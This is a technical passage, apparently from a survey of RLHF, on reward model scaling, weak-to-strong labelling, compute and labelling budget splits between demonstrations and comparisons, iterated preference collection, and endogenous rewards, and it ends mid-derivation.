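*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) may have reached that point with reward models for generated video. Annotators marked 250,000 videos as passing or failing on whether the motion looked physically possible, whether people and objects were deformed, and whether the video matched its prompt. The researchers built training pairs from these labels and used them to train InternVL3 models of three sizes. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out videos like those in the training data and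 on videos from other generators.

| Test | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and deformity, familiar videos | 76.3% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Physics and deformity, other generators | 77.7% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| Match with prompt, familiar videos | 77.5% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| Match with prompt, other generators | 58.5% | 63.5% | 65.3% |

Increasing the reward model from 1 to 8 billion parameters helped everywhere, and most on unfamiliar videos. Going from 8 to 14 billion added almost nothing, except that accuracy in judging how well videos from other generators matched their prompts rose by 1.8 points. On videos from other generators, the average score gap between good and bad videos also shrank for both kinds of judgement.

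Lian and colleagues think the largest model probably needed more data or more varied data, and may have overfit. They also suggest that 8 billion parameters may already be enough for the task. They didn't vary the number of labels, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Errors in the test labels would also limit measured accuracy at any model size, and when five annotators marked the same videos, their agreement was only 77%.

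The shrinking gap in scores may matter more than the flat accuracy. In another test, Lian and colleagues added a second term to the reward model's training loss. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.3%, but the gap between the scores of good and bad videos narrowed by a fifth. The video generator trained against that reward model produced worse videos. As with the story-writing policies, held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the reward model would work in training.

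### When the labeller is weaker than the reward model

More labels don't necessarily help if the labeller makes systematic mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on human comparisons of ChatGPT answers, had it label new comparisons, and trained a much larger reward model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model directly on human labels. The result is the share of the gap that the large model recovers,

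$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak labeller}}{\text{accuracy with human labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak labeller}}.$$

For reward models, Burns and colleagues usually found that the large model recovered roughly a tenth of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model could reach with human labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 75%, recovering a tenth of the gap would mean an accuracy of 61.5%. The share almost never exceeded a fifth, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap.

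When the reward model was much larger than the model that labeled its data, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to reproduce the small model's errors. Training in stages through models of intermediate size, with each model labeling data for the next larger one, worked for chess puzzles but not for reward models. First training the large model to predict the text of the answers, without the human preference labels, raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping training at the best point, which the researchers could identify only by checking against human labels, brought the share to 30 or 40%.

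These results suggest that the gains from a larger reward model depend on the labeller. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, the labels came from a gold model larger than any reward model trained on them, so a larger reward model could keep getting closer to the labeller. When the labeller was the smaller model, most of the extra capacity was wasted. The results of Hou and colleagues are consistent with this, since their larger reward model helped where labels recorded correctness but not where they recorded preferences. With human labellers, a larger reward model may or may not help, depending on whether the labellers can tell which of two answers is better.

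Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may make the problem look easier than it will be. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Their training text also contains good human judgements, which won't exist for work that no person can evaluate.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the same setup of a weak labeller, a strong student and a strong model with true labels, and tests the reward models when preferences shift away from those in training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically studies a simplified case in which the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and the labeller is a small network that has specialised in one task. It examines whether a larger network can learn that task from the labeller through ordinary gradient training without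 losing its other abilities.

Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and trained no policy against them. They list such training as future work, and the later results on stories and video make it more pressing.

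## How should compute be split between generating, scoring and updating?

The compute a model uses depends on both its size and the number of tokens it processes and generates. A reward model that takes little compute to train can still take a lot to run, because it has to process every rollout.

### A cost account for two 8-billion-parameter models

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 100,000 comparisons and uses it to train a policy of the same size on one million rollouts. Every answer is 500 tokens long. Running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition). Training takes about 6, because it runs the model and then calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes roughly twice as many operations as running it. The table assumes one pass over the comparisons and one over the rollouts, and leaves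 out the prompts.

| Step | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Total operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 100 million | 6 | $4.8\times10^{18}$ | 9% |
| Generating rollouts | 500 million | 2 | $8\times10^{18}$ | 15% |
| Scoring them | 500 million | 2 | $8\times10^{18}$ | 15% |
| Running the starting model for the KL penalty | 500 million | 2 | $8\times10^{18}$ | 15% |
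| Updating the policy | 500 million | 6 | $24\times10^{18}$ | 45% |

Training the reward model takes 9% of the compute, and training and running it together take 24%. Dropping the KL penalty removes the need to run the starting model, which raises these shares to 11% and 29%. Adding a PPO value network as large as the policy lowers the combined share from 24% to about 15%.

If the developer generates ten times as many rollouts without adding comparisons, training the reward model falls to 1% of total compute. Scoring still takes about a sixth, because every new rollout needs a score. A reward model as large as the policy therefore uses a significant share of compute however long the policy trains.

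The reward model probably accounts for less than 24% of the GPU bill, because operations don't all take the same amount of time. The policy generates one token at a time, which leaves much of the GPU idle, while the reward model can process a whole answer at once.

### Labels against compute

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* prices a human annotation at 50 cents to a dollar and a synthetic one at about a tenth of a cent. Training compute costs less, from 0.002 cents per example for a 1-billion-parameter model learning from demonstrations to 0.03 cents for an 8-billion-parameter model learning by DPO. These figures exclude rollouts and the reward model, but they give a rough price per operation. If 0.03 cents pays for one DPO step on two 500-token answers ($6.4\times10^{13}$ operations), all the compute in the table costs about 250 dollars.

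Human labels for the 100,000 comparisons would cost $50,000 to $100,000, while labels from a language model would cost about $100. The compute estimate is probably too low, since the paper's models were trained with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen network. But even at ten times the estimate, compute would cost a twentieth as much as the cheapest human labels.

With human labels, the label budget is therefore the limiting factor. One comparison at 50 cents costs as much as about 2,200 rollouts, including scoring and updating. The developer can afford as much policy training as the comparisons will support, so overoptimisation limits training before cost does. Making the reward model ten times as large would add only about 1% to the total cost.

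With synthetic labels, a comparison costs as much as four or five rollouts, so ten rollouts per comparison are enough to make compute the larger expense. The paper argues that annotation outweighs compute even with these labels, which is true of the training whose cost it measured.

Compute also becomes more important as models grow, because the price of a label doesn't depend on the size of the model that learns from it. With 50 times as many parameters in both models and rollouts of 16,000 tokens, one rollout would cost about 36 cents, not much less than a cheap human comparison. (People would also need longer to compare answers of that length, so labels would get more expensive too.)

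### An experiment with the split

Wilhelm and Kao divide reinforcement-learning compute into search (generating rollouts), reward (scoring them) and learning (updating the policy). They describe each run by its update fraction, $\rho$, which is the compute for learning divided by the total for all three. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, $\rho$ is 0.6 if we count only these three parts.

They trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics problems with GRPO and LoRA, sampling two answers of up to 2,048 tokens per problem. At each of three compute levels, they varied the split by changing the size of LoRA's added matrices, and adjusted the number of updates to keep total compute roughly equal across runs. In some runs, they compared policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Because a larger model uses more compute per token, the 7-billion-parameter policy got only about a fifth as many updates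 as the smallest one.

The other runs kept the policy at 3 billion parameters and varied the reward. Three rewards were rules: one checked only the final answer, one also rewarded the right format, and one gave partial credit. The other two were a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and a proxy for one that takes less compute. For each reward, the table shows the update fraction of the run that scored highest on that reward, the highest accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, and the highest score from a judge of reasoning quality.

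| Reward | Best observed $\rho$ | Highest accuracy | Highest judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.72 | 70.8% | not tested |
| Answer and format | 0.72 | 69.8% | not tested |
| Partial credit | 0.72 | 70.2% | 0.780 |
| Proxy for a process reward model | 0.45 | 70.8% | 0.767 |
| 7B process reward model | 0.44 | 71.4% | 0.761 |

It looks as if a policy needs less updating when a learned model supplies the reward. But most of the change in $\rho$ comes from bookkeeping. In Wilhelm and Kao's accounting, a policy of size $N$ and a reward model of size $R$ give

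$$\rho = \frac{6fN}{6fN + 2(N+R)},$$

if we use the usual counts of 2 and 6 and assume that the policy learns once from every token it generates. Here $f$ is the cost of a LoRA update relative to a full one, which they set at slightly more than 0.85. With $N = 3$ billion and no reward model, $\rho$ is 0.72. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model it is 0.43. Two runs with exactly the same rollouts and updates would therefore show almost the whole shift. Wilhelm and Kao themselves warn that the lower fraction isn't evidence that process reward models require less learning.

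The same formula suggests that the experiment hardly varied the split. Even if LoRA's added matrices were a tenth the size of the network, $\rho$ would rise only from 0.718 to 0.722. So the best observed value for each reward may be close to the only value possible with that reward. The proxy's $\rho$ is puzzling because it matches what the formula gives for a reward model of about 6 billion parameters, yet Wilhelm and Kao describe the proxy as inexpensive.

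Wilhelm and Kao's curve fits give another reason to doubt that $\rho$ had much effect. They fitted several curves to the runs with different policy sizes and tested how well each predicted held-out runs. A constant, which ignores $\rho$, had the lowest average error. They attributed this to noise and to mixing model sizes and LoRA settings.

The best setting also changed with the evaluation target. Accuracy was usually highest at the setting with the most updating, while the judge rated a middle setting best for all three rewards it assessed. A developer who tuned the split on one target could easily pick the wrong split for another.

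The comparison also gives some evidence on whether a reward model is worth its compute. The process reward model beat the simplest rule by 0.6 points, which is well within chance because the standard error on 500 problems is about 2 points. At matched compute it did about as well as the rule, before counting the compute used to train it. However, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the summary of the bridge story.

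### How many rollouts for each prompt?

A developer also has to decide whether to sample more answers to the same prompts or use more prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the gap between the reward measured on a sample and the true reward of a given policy. With $n$ prompts and $k$ rollouts for each, the sampling part of the bound is proportional to

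$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

If every rollout costs the same, a fixed budget fixes $nk$ and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when $n$ is as large as possible, so the best choice is one rollout per prompt. Reading a new prompt has a cost too, however, and further rollouts from the same prompt avoid it. When reading a prompt costs $c_p$ and writing an answer costs $c_d$, the best number becomes

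$$k = \max\left\{1,\ (c_p/c_d)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

If the prompt is a long news story that takes eight times as much compute to read as the summary takes to write, the rule gives four rollouts. If a prompt takes less compute than its answer, the rule still gives one. A refinement in the paper also allows more rollouts when answers to the same prompt vary a lot in reward.

The bound has a separate term for the reward model's mistakes. It is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. More rollouts do not reduce this term. The paper gives no formula for how many comparisons to collect, but it recommends more relevant ones, especially comparisons of answers like those the current policy writes.

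A rough calculation suggests that the reward model's error will usually be the largest term in the bound. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, one rollout each and rewards between zero and one, the sampling terms total about 0.017 at 95% confidence, ignoring the KL penalty. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 contributes at least 0.1. By this bound, better labels would help far more than more prompts or rollouts.

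The bound concerns how accurately a developer can measure a policy, not how quickly the policy learns. GRPO can't learn from one rollout per prompt, because it scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rollouts per problem lead to the best policy, in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. It defined compute as the number of problems in a batch, times the rollouts per problem, times the number of updates. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward model.

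The best number of rollouts per problem rose with total compute and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and larger values up to 2,048 didn't help. On problems solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off at a smaller number. On the easier set, changing the number of problems per batch moved the final reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for rollouts per problem.

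Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of many rollouts partly to interference, where an update that helps with one problem harms performance on another. More rollouts per problem spread progress more evenly across problems. On easy problems they mainly made the policy more consistent, while on hard ones they helped it find rare correct answers. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight rollouts have a 34% chance of including a correct answer, and 64 rollouts have a 96% chance. When all the rollouts fail, they give GRPO no learning signal. The very largest numbers of rollouts weren't best on the hard set because many of its problems yielded no correct answers, and updating more often on the solvable ones was a better use of compute.

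A reward model would add the same amount of compute to every rollout, so it wouldn't change how much compute more rollouts per problem take relative to more updates. It could change how useful each is, though, because it can rank two wrong answers, which gives the policy something to learn from even when every answer fails. The quality of the reward model seems to matter too, since extra answers per prompt helped less with the larger reward model in Hou and colleagues' runs.

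### Reinforcement learning against pretraining

Generating, scoring and updating all compete with pretraining for compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining for InstructGPT and 3.75% as much for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The best share may be much higher. The law fitted in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives reinforcement learning about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

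The subject of that experiment was chess. The models learned first from records of human games, then from worked examples of puzzles, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles where a program checked every move. The law behind the shares is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss after pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of compute. More pretraining improves the result in two ways, by raising the first term and by making each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute more valuable. But its benefits diminish, and past some point the next unit of compute does more good in reinforcement learning.

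The runs themselves show the same trend. For a 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% along the frontier of best results. This applies to solving a puzzle in one attempt. When the goal was to solve it at least once in 16 attempts, extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics text. Longer pretraining again led to faster improvement under reinforcement learning, but they didn't work out the best split for this model.

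The chess program's checks use almost no compute. Suppose instead that a reward model used 24% of the compute in the reinforcement-learning stage, as in the account for two 8-billion-parameter models. Each rollout would take 32% more compute, but under the law this would lower $R$ by nearly the same amount for every split, so the best split would barely change. The reward model would use about 5% of all compute when reinforcement learning takes 20%, and 7% when it takes 28%, so its share of the whole budget could grow even if its share of the reinforcement-learning stage stayed the same.

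### When a better reward is worth more than further updates

Khatri and colleagues found that reward during reinforcement learning follows a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half the possible gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest.

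Some changes to the training method mainly affected how quickly the policy approached the ceiling, while others raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. Allowing longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. The experiments didn't test better rewards, since a program checked the answers in every run. Richer rewards and more expensive verifiers are left to future work.

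A better learned reward would probably raise the ceiling, because larger reward models led to higher peaks in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The table compares a five-point rise in the ceiling with a doubling of compute, for a made-up policy with $R_0 = 0.20$, $A = 0.60$ and $b = 2$.

| Compute so far | Reward | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from raising the ceiling to 0.65 |
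|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.400 | 0.120 | 0.025 |
| $2C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.520 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| $4C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.576 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| $8C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.594 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

Early in training, more compute is worth more. By the time the policy has used four times $C_{\text{mid}}$, the better reward is worth nearly three times as much as a doubling. In general, raising the ceiling by a small amount $\delta$ beats increasing compute by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ when

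$$\delta > b\,(A-R)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $A - R$ is the distance still left to the ceiling.

In the 8-billion-parameter account, a developer with a source of reward that required no compute could put 32% more compute into everything else. To justify its compute, the reward model would therefore have to raise the ceiling by about 11 points at $C_{\text{mid}}$, but by only one point at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

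Most developers may never get that far along the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears well beyond the compute available to most runs, so several groups instead fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as in the chess study. Both kinds of curve predicted performance on mathematics reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable on coding and planning. On a straight line, every doubling of compute adds the same amount of performance, and 32% more compute adds four-tenths of that amount. The improvement a reward model must bring to justify the compute it uses is then the same at every budget.

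Neither curve accounts for overoptimisation, because both describe rewards that a program checks. Once a policy starts to overoptimise a learned reward, further updates make it worse, so spare compute is better used on the reward model or saved.

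## How should a labelling budget be split between demonstrations and comparisons?

When people do the labelling, labels cost far more than compute, so what the labellers do matters more than how the developer divides the GPU time. A labeller can write an answer for the policy to imitate or choose between two existing answers. Several groups have tested how to divide a budget between these two tasks, but almost always in pipelines without a reward model. Others have tested whether to buy comparisons all at once or in rounds as the policy improves.

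### What each label teaches

A demonstration for the bridge story is a summary that a labeller wrote. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy on demonstrations by minimising $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, which makes every token of the summary more likely. This can teach the policy to write kinds of answers it would almost never have produced alone. But it trains the policy to copy the labeller's phrasing as much as to mention the detour, and because the loss is computed only on the labeller's summary, it gives no direct feedback on the policy's own mistakes.

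A comparison records only which of two summaries is better. If both leave out an important detail, such as a detour, the label won't show the omission. But comparisons do show which differences matter to readers, whether the developer uses them to train a reward model or to train the policy directly.

### Demonstrations first, then mostly comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, did more than a thousand training runs on four tasks: summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 labels and allocated 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it to demonstrations. They trained each model on the demonstrations first, then used DPO to train it on the comparisons.

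With fewer than about 1,000 labels, using them all for demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, mixtures with more comparisons did better. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 labels, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 labels, three quarters of them demonstrations. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a different method of learning from preferences, gave a similar pattern.

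Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. DPO on 10,000 comparisons encouraged some reasoning but did not reliably teach the required format. When Raghavendra and colleagues spent up to a tenth of the same budget on demonstrations, performance on mathematics improved by 15 to 20%. They think DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made it hard to learn such a different style of answer. Lowering the penalty helped slightly, which fits this explanation.

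These runs don't show whether the number of demonstrations the policy needs stays fixed or grows in proportion to the labelling budget. If 1,000 demonstrations are enough to teach the format at any budget, their share should fall from 10% of 10,000 labels to 1% of 100,000. But the share may not fall much if harder tasks keep requiring new kinds of answer.

### How much does the exact split matter?

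In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Jingtan Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same four tasks, with three families of models and budgets of up to 15,000 labels. Most models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and some runs used one with 14 billion. Instead of looking for the single best split, they looked for all the splits that do nearly as well. If $r$ is the share of the budget that goes to demonstrations and $P(N,r,B)$ is the score of a model with $N$ parameters and budget $B$, the near-optimal region is

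$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B) = \Big\{\, r\in[0,1] \;:\; P(N,r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(N,r',B) \Big\}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the best score the developer is willing to lose. If the best split gives 70% accuracy, a tolerance of 10% admits every split that scores at least 63%. The researchers tested the same five shares as Raghavendra and colleagues and measured the region's width from the lowest admitted share to the highest. They excluded budgets below 5,000 from the main analysis because the results were erratic.

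At a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal region covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks, so a developer can choose a split far from the best one and still keep nine tenths of the best score. But losing a tenth of the score can erase everything preference training added. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised a policy's average score from 50.7 to at most 53.9, so at a 10% tolerance the policy would have counted as near-optimal even before reinforcement learning.

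Two of the four scores are also doubtful measures of quality. The summarisation score was ROUGE-L, and Stiennon and colleagues found that word-overlap scores like it were a poor guide to people's preferences. The helpfulness score came from a small reward model, and its zero point is arbitrary. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after it, so a 10% tolerance sets the threshold at 2.07. Adding ten to every score would lower the threshold to the equivalent of 1.07, which the untrained model would easily pass. The results for mathematics and instruction following are easier to interpret because they use accuracy.

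### Using a small model to choose the split

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a small model can predict a good split for a larger one. The best split did not transfer consistently, but the range of near-optimal splits usually did. They recommend training the smallest model in a family at all five shares, finding the shares that score within 5 or 10% of its best, and using the midpoint of that range for the large model. In their runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this midpoint fell within the large model's near-optimal range 94.3% of the time at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%.

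A wide region is easy to land in, so a fairer test is whether the small model does better than splitting the budget in half. The table gives the fraction of cases in which each method landed in the larger model's region.

| Models and task | Tolerance | Small-model search | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Llama, instructions | 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
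| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama, instructions | 10% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The search is clearly better at the stricter tolerance. It also uses little compute, since five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model take about as long as one run of an 8-billion-parameter model (roughly 100 GPU-minutes with 10,000 labels).

The labels are a bigger problem. Testing every split of a 10,000-label budget, from all demonstrations to all comparisons, takes 10,000 of each. That is twice the budget, and a developer who had all those labels could train on all of them. The method makes more sense when suitable labels already exist and the developer is planning a new collection for a similar task.

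The near-optimal region generally widened as models grew. Wang and colleagues call this a "fixed-tolerance phenomenon", because 10% of a higher score is a larger margin. If a small model's best accuracy is 40% and a large model's is 80%, the small model can lose 4 points and still count as near-optimal, while the large one can lose 8. They do not conclude from the widening that the split matters less for large models.

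With the same margin in points for every model, based on the smallest model's score, much of the widening remained for Qwen but less for Llama. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, only one of the five shares was good enough.

### When demonstrations and comparisons have different prices

If a demonstration costs $p_d$, a comparison costs $p_c$ and the developer spends a share $r$ of the money $B$ on demonstrations, the numbers of labels are

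$$n_d = \frac{rB}{p_d}, \qquad n_c = \frac{(1-r)B}{p_c}.$$

At GPT-4o prices, Raghavendra and colleagues paid 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison. For human labels, they cite 50 cents to a dollar per demonstration and 67 cents per comparison, so a demonstration might cost between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a comparison. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the budget on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

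Wang and colleagues found that the range of near-optimal splits usually widened as demonstrations became more expensive. This may be partly because the same shift in spending then changes the mix of training data less. When demonstrations and comparisons cost the same, raising demonstrations' share of the budget from 25% to 75% also raises their share of the labels from 25% to 75%. When a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, the same shift raises their share of the labels only from 3% to 23%.

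The split mattered much more when the budget was measured in GPU time, where a DPO example takes two to three times as much as a demonstration. For Llama models on mathematics, the range of splits with results within 10% of the best had zero width at 1 billion parameters, 6% at 3 billion and 25% at 8 billion. The best split was the same at all three sizes, so it could still be found using the smallest model.

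### What changes when the comparisons train a reward model?

Raghavendra and colleagues chose methods without a reward model because these are simpler and allow every run to use the same data. Wang and colleagues also used DPO for most of their runs. They trained some Llama policies with GRPO, and the near-optimal regions again transferred better than the single best split. But the rewards in those GRPO runs came from the same measures that later scored the policies. For helpfulness, the measure was an existing reward model, so the budget did not include its training labels and the final evaluation could not detect its mistakes.

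Neither study therefore measures how much of a labelling budget should go to a reward model. A reward model could make comparisons more valuable, as it did in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where it added 10 to 12 points without any new labels. If comparisons become this much more valuable and demonstrations don't, the best split should move towards comparisons. But the reward model usually starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, so good demonstrations might improve it too. No experiment has varied the split with a reward model trained from the same budget.

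### Should the developer buy all the comparisons at the start?

If labellers compare only the starting policy's summaries of the bridge story, many pairs will contrast a summary that includes the vote with one that doesn't. After some training, nearly every summary includes the vote. A summary's quality may then depend on whether it gives the right month for the detour, and the old comparisons may contain few pairs that differ on that point. In iterated RLHF, the developer therefore has labellers compare outputs from the newly trained policy, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again.

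*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it is better to collect comparisons during training or before it, using the original model's answers. Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries from the policy whose comparisons were collected during training 71% of the time. The timing made little difference on tasks about continuing a text in a given style, possibly because those tasks need very little data.

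Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a closer comparison with 52-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another on a mixture of the same size, drawn equally from early models, best-of-N sampling and policies already trained by RLHF. They then trained a policy against each reward model using the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture.

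This is good evidence that later answers are more useful to label, but it understates the mixture's cost. The RLHF policies that generated some of the answers had learned from earlier comparisons, many of which the mixture left out. A developer starting from nothing would have to buy those comparisons too. The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models but only 67% of those from the RLHF policies.

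### Is it the freshness or the number of labels?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with 1,000 new comparisons in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. They compared three ways of training each round's reward model: on all the comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a constant-size sample from all rounds.

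All three methods ended with better policies than the first round produced. Beyond about 200 nats from the starting policy, the first round's gold reward fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive. Larger training sets can't explain all of the improvement, because two of the methods never trained a reward model on more comparisons than the first round did. Using all the comparisons still worked best, so the number of labels also mattered. Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

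Wolf and colleagues did not test buying all 4,000 comparisons at the start, so their experiment can't show how much collecting them in rounds helped. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable method. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even though the reward model had new labels.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that does hold the number of labels equal. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on up to 200,000 comparisons, with human choices simulated by a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline method compared only answers from the starting policy. A periodic method used the same training procedure but switched to answers from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and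 it did much better for the same number of labels. This is the cleanest evidence for collecting comparisons in rounds, because little else differed between the two methods.

Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. It updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, but it differed from the offline method in other ways as well:

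- It sampled sixteen answers to each prompt and asked for a label on the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, which it judged by the disagreement among 100 small networks attached to the reward model. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, "positive" against "neutral" is a useful pair to label, while "positive" against "positive sentiment" is not.
- It trained the policy partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the sixteen, whereas the offline method used random pairs.
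- It added a small positive number to every reinforcement signal, which prevented a collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods.

The tenfold saving in labels therefore comes from fresh labels, better-chosen pairs and more search together. The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving at a million labels. That prediction assumes that two fitted curves keep their shape, with the offline curve extrapolated from 200,000 labels to a billion.

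Asghari and colleagues also tried to learn from fresh comparisons without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online method that used a reward model. So fresh labels don't seem to remove the need for a reward model, at least when both methods get the same number of labels. The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, and another group might find a better way to train the policy directly.

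### What the rounds cost

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main difficulties with preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on answers from the model in training. Collecting comparisons in rounds makes the first difficulty worse, because labellers have to wait for each new policy. It also takes more compute. Suppose the developer of the two 8-billion-parameter models buys the 100,000 comparisons in four equal rounds, and after each round retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarts the policy. The compute bill rises nearly fourfold, from about $250 to a little under $1,000.

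The extra compute for the rounds costs very little next to $50,000 or more for human labels, so even a small improvement from fresher comparisons would justify it. Labels from a language model would cost about $100 in total. For about $1,100 more, the developer could buy ten times as many at the start and train the reward model on them. That is not much more than the extra compute for the rounds, so whether the rounds are worthwhile depends on how many old labels a fresh one can replace.

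## Does the base model already contain a reward model?

Buying labels makes sense only if they add information that the base model lacks. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary next-token training already produces a reward model, which anyone can extract from the base model's outputs without collecting any comparisons. They call it the endogenous reward and suggest that the separate reward-modelling stage may become obsolete.

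The algebra is correct, but the recovered reward for a whole answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that answer. This reward is useful only if likely answers are good ones.

### From next-token prediction to a reward

The argument begins by treating writing as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that this decision problem lacks a reward. Text, unlike a game, comes with no score, so the reward has to come from data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, assuming the behaviour was good.

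Li and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text chose their tokens according to

$$\pi_E(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

The soft Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for choosing token $a$ now plus the value of continuing well afterwards, and $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. Such a writer usually picks good tokens but occasionally picks bad ones.

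A language model has the same form. It computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities with the same formula. One standard method of inverse reinforcement learning finds the Q-function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Next-token training solves the same problem, with the training text as the observed behaviour and the logits as the Q-function, so the trained model's logits $f$ are a solution for $Q$.

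The last step recovers the reward by subtracting the value of the state that a token leads to:

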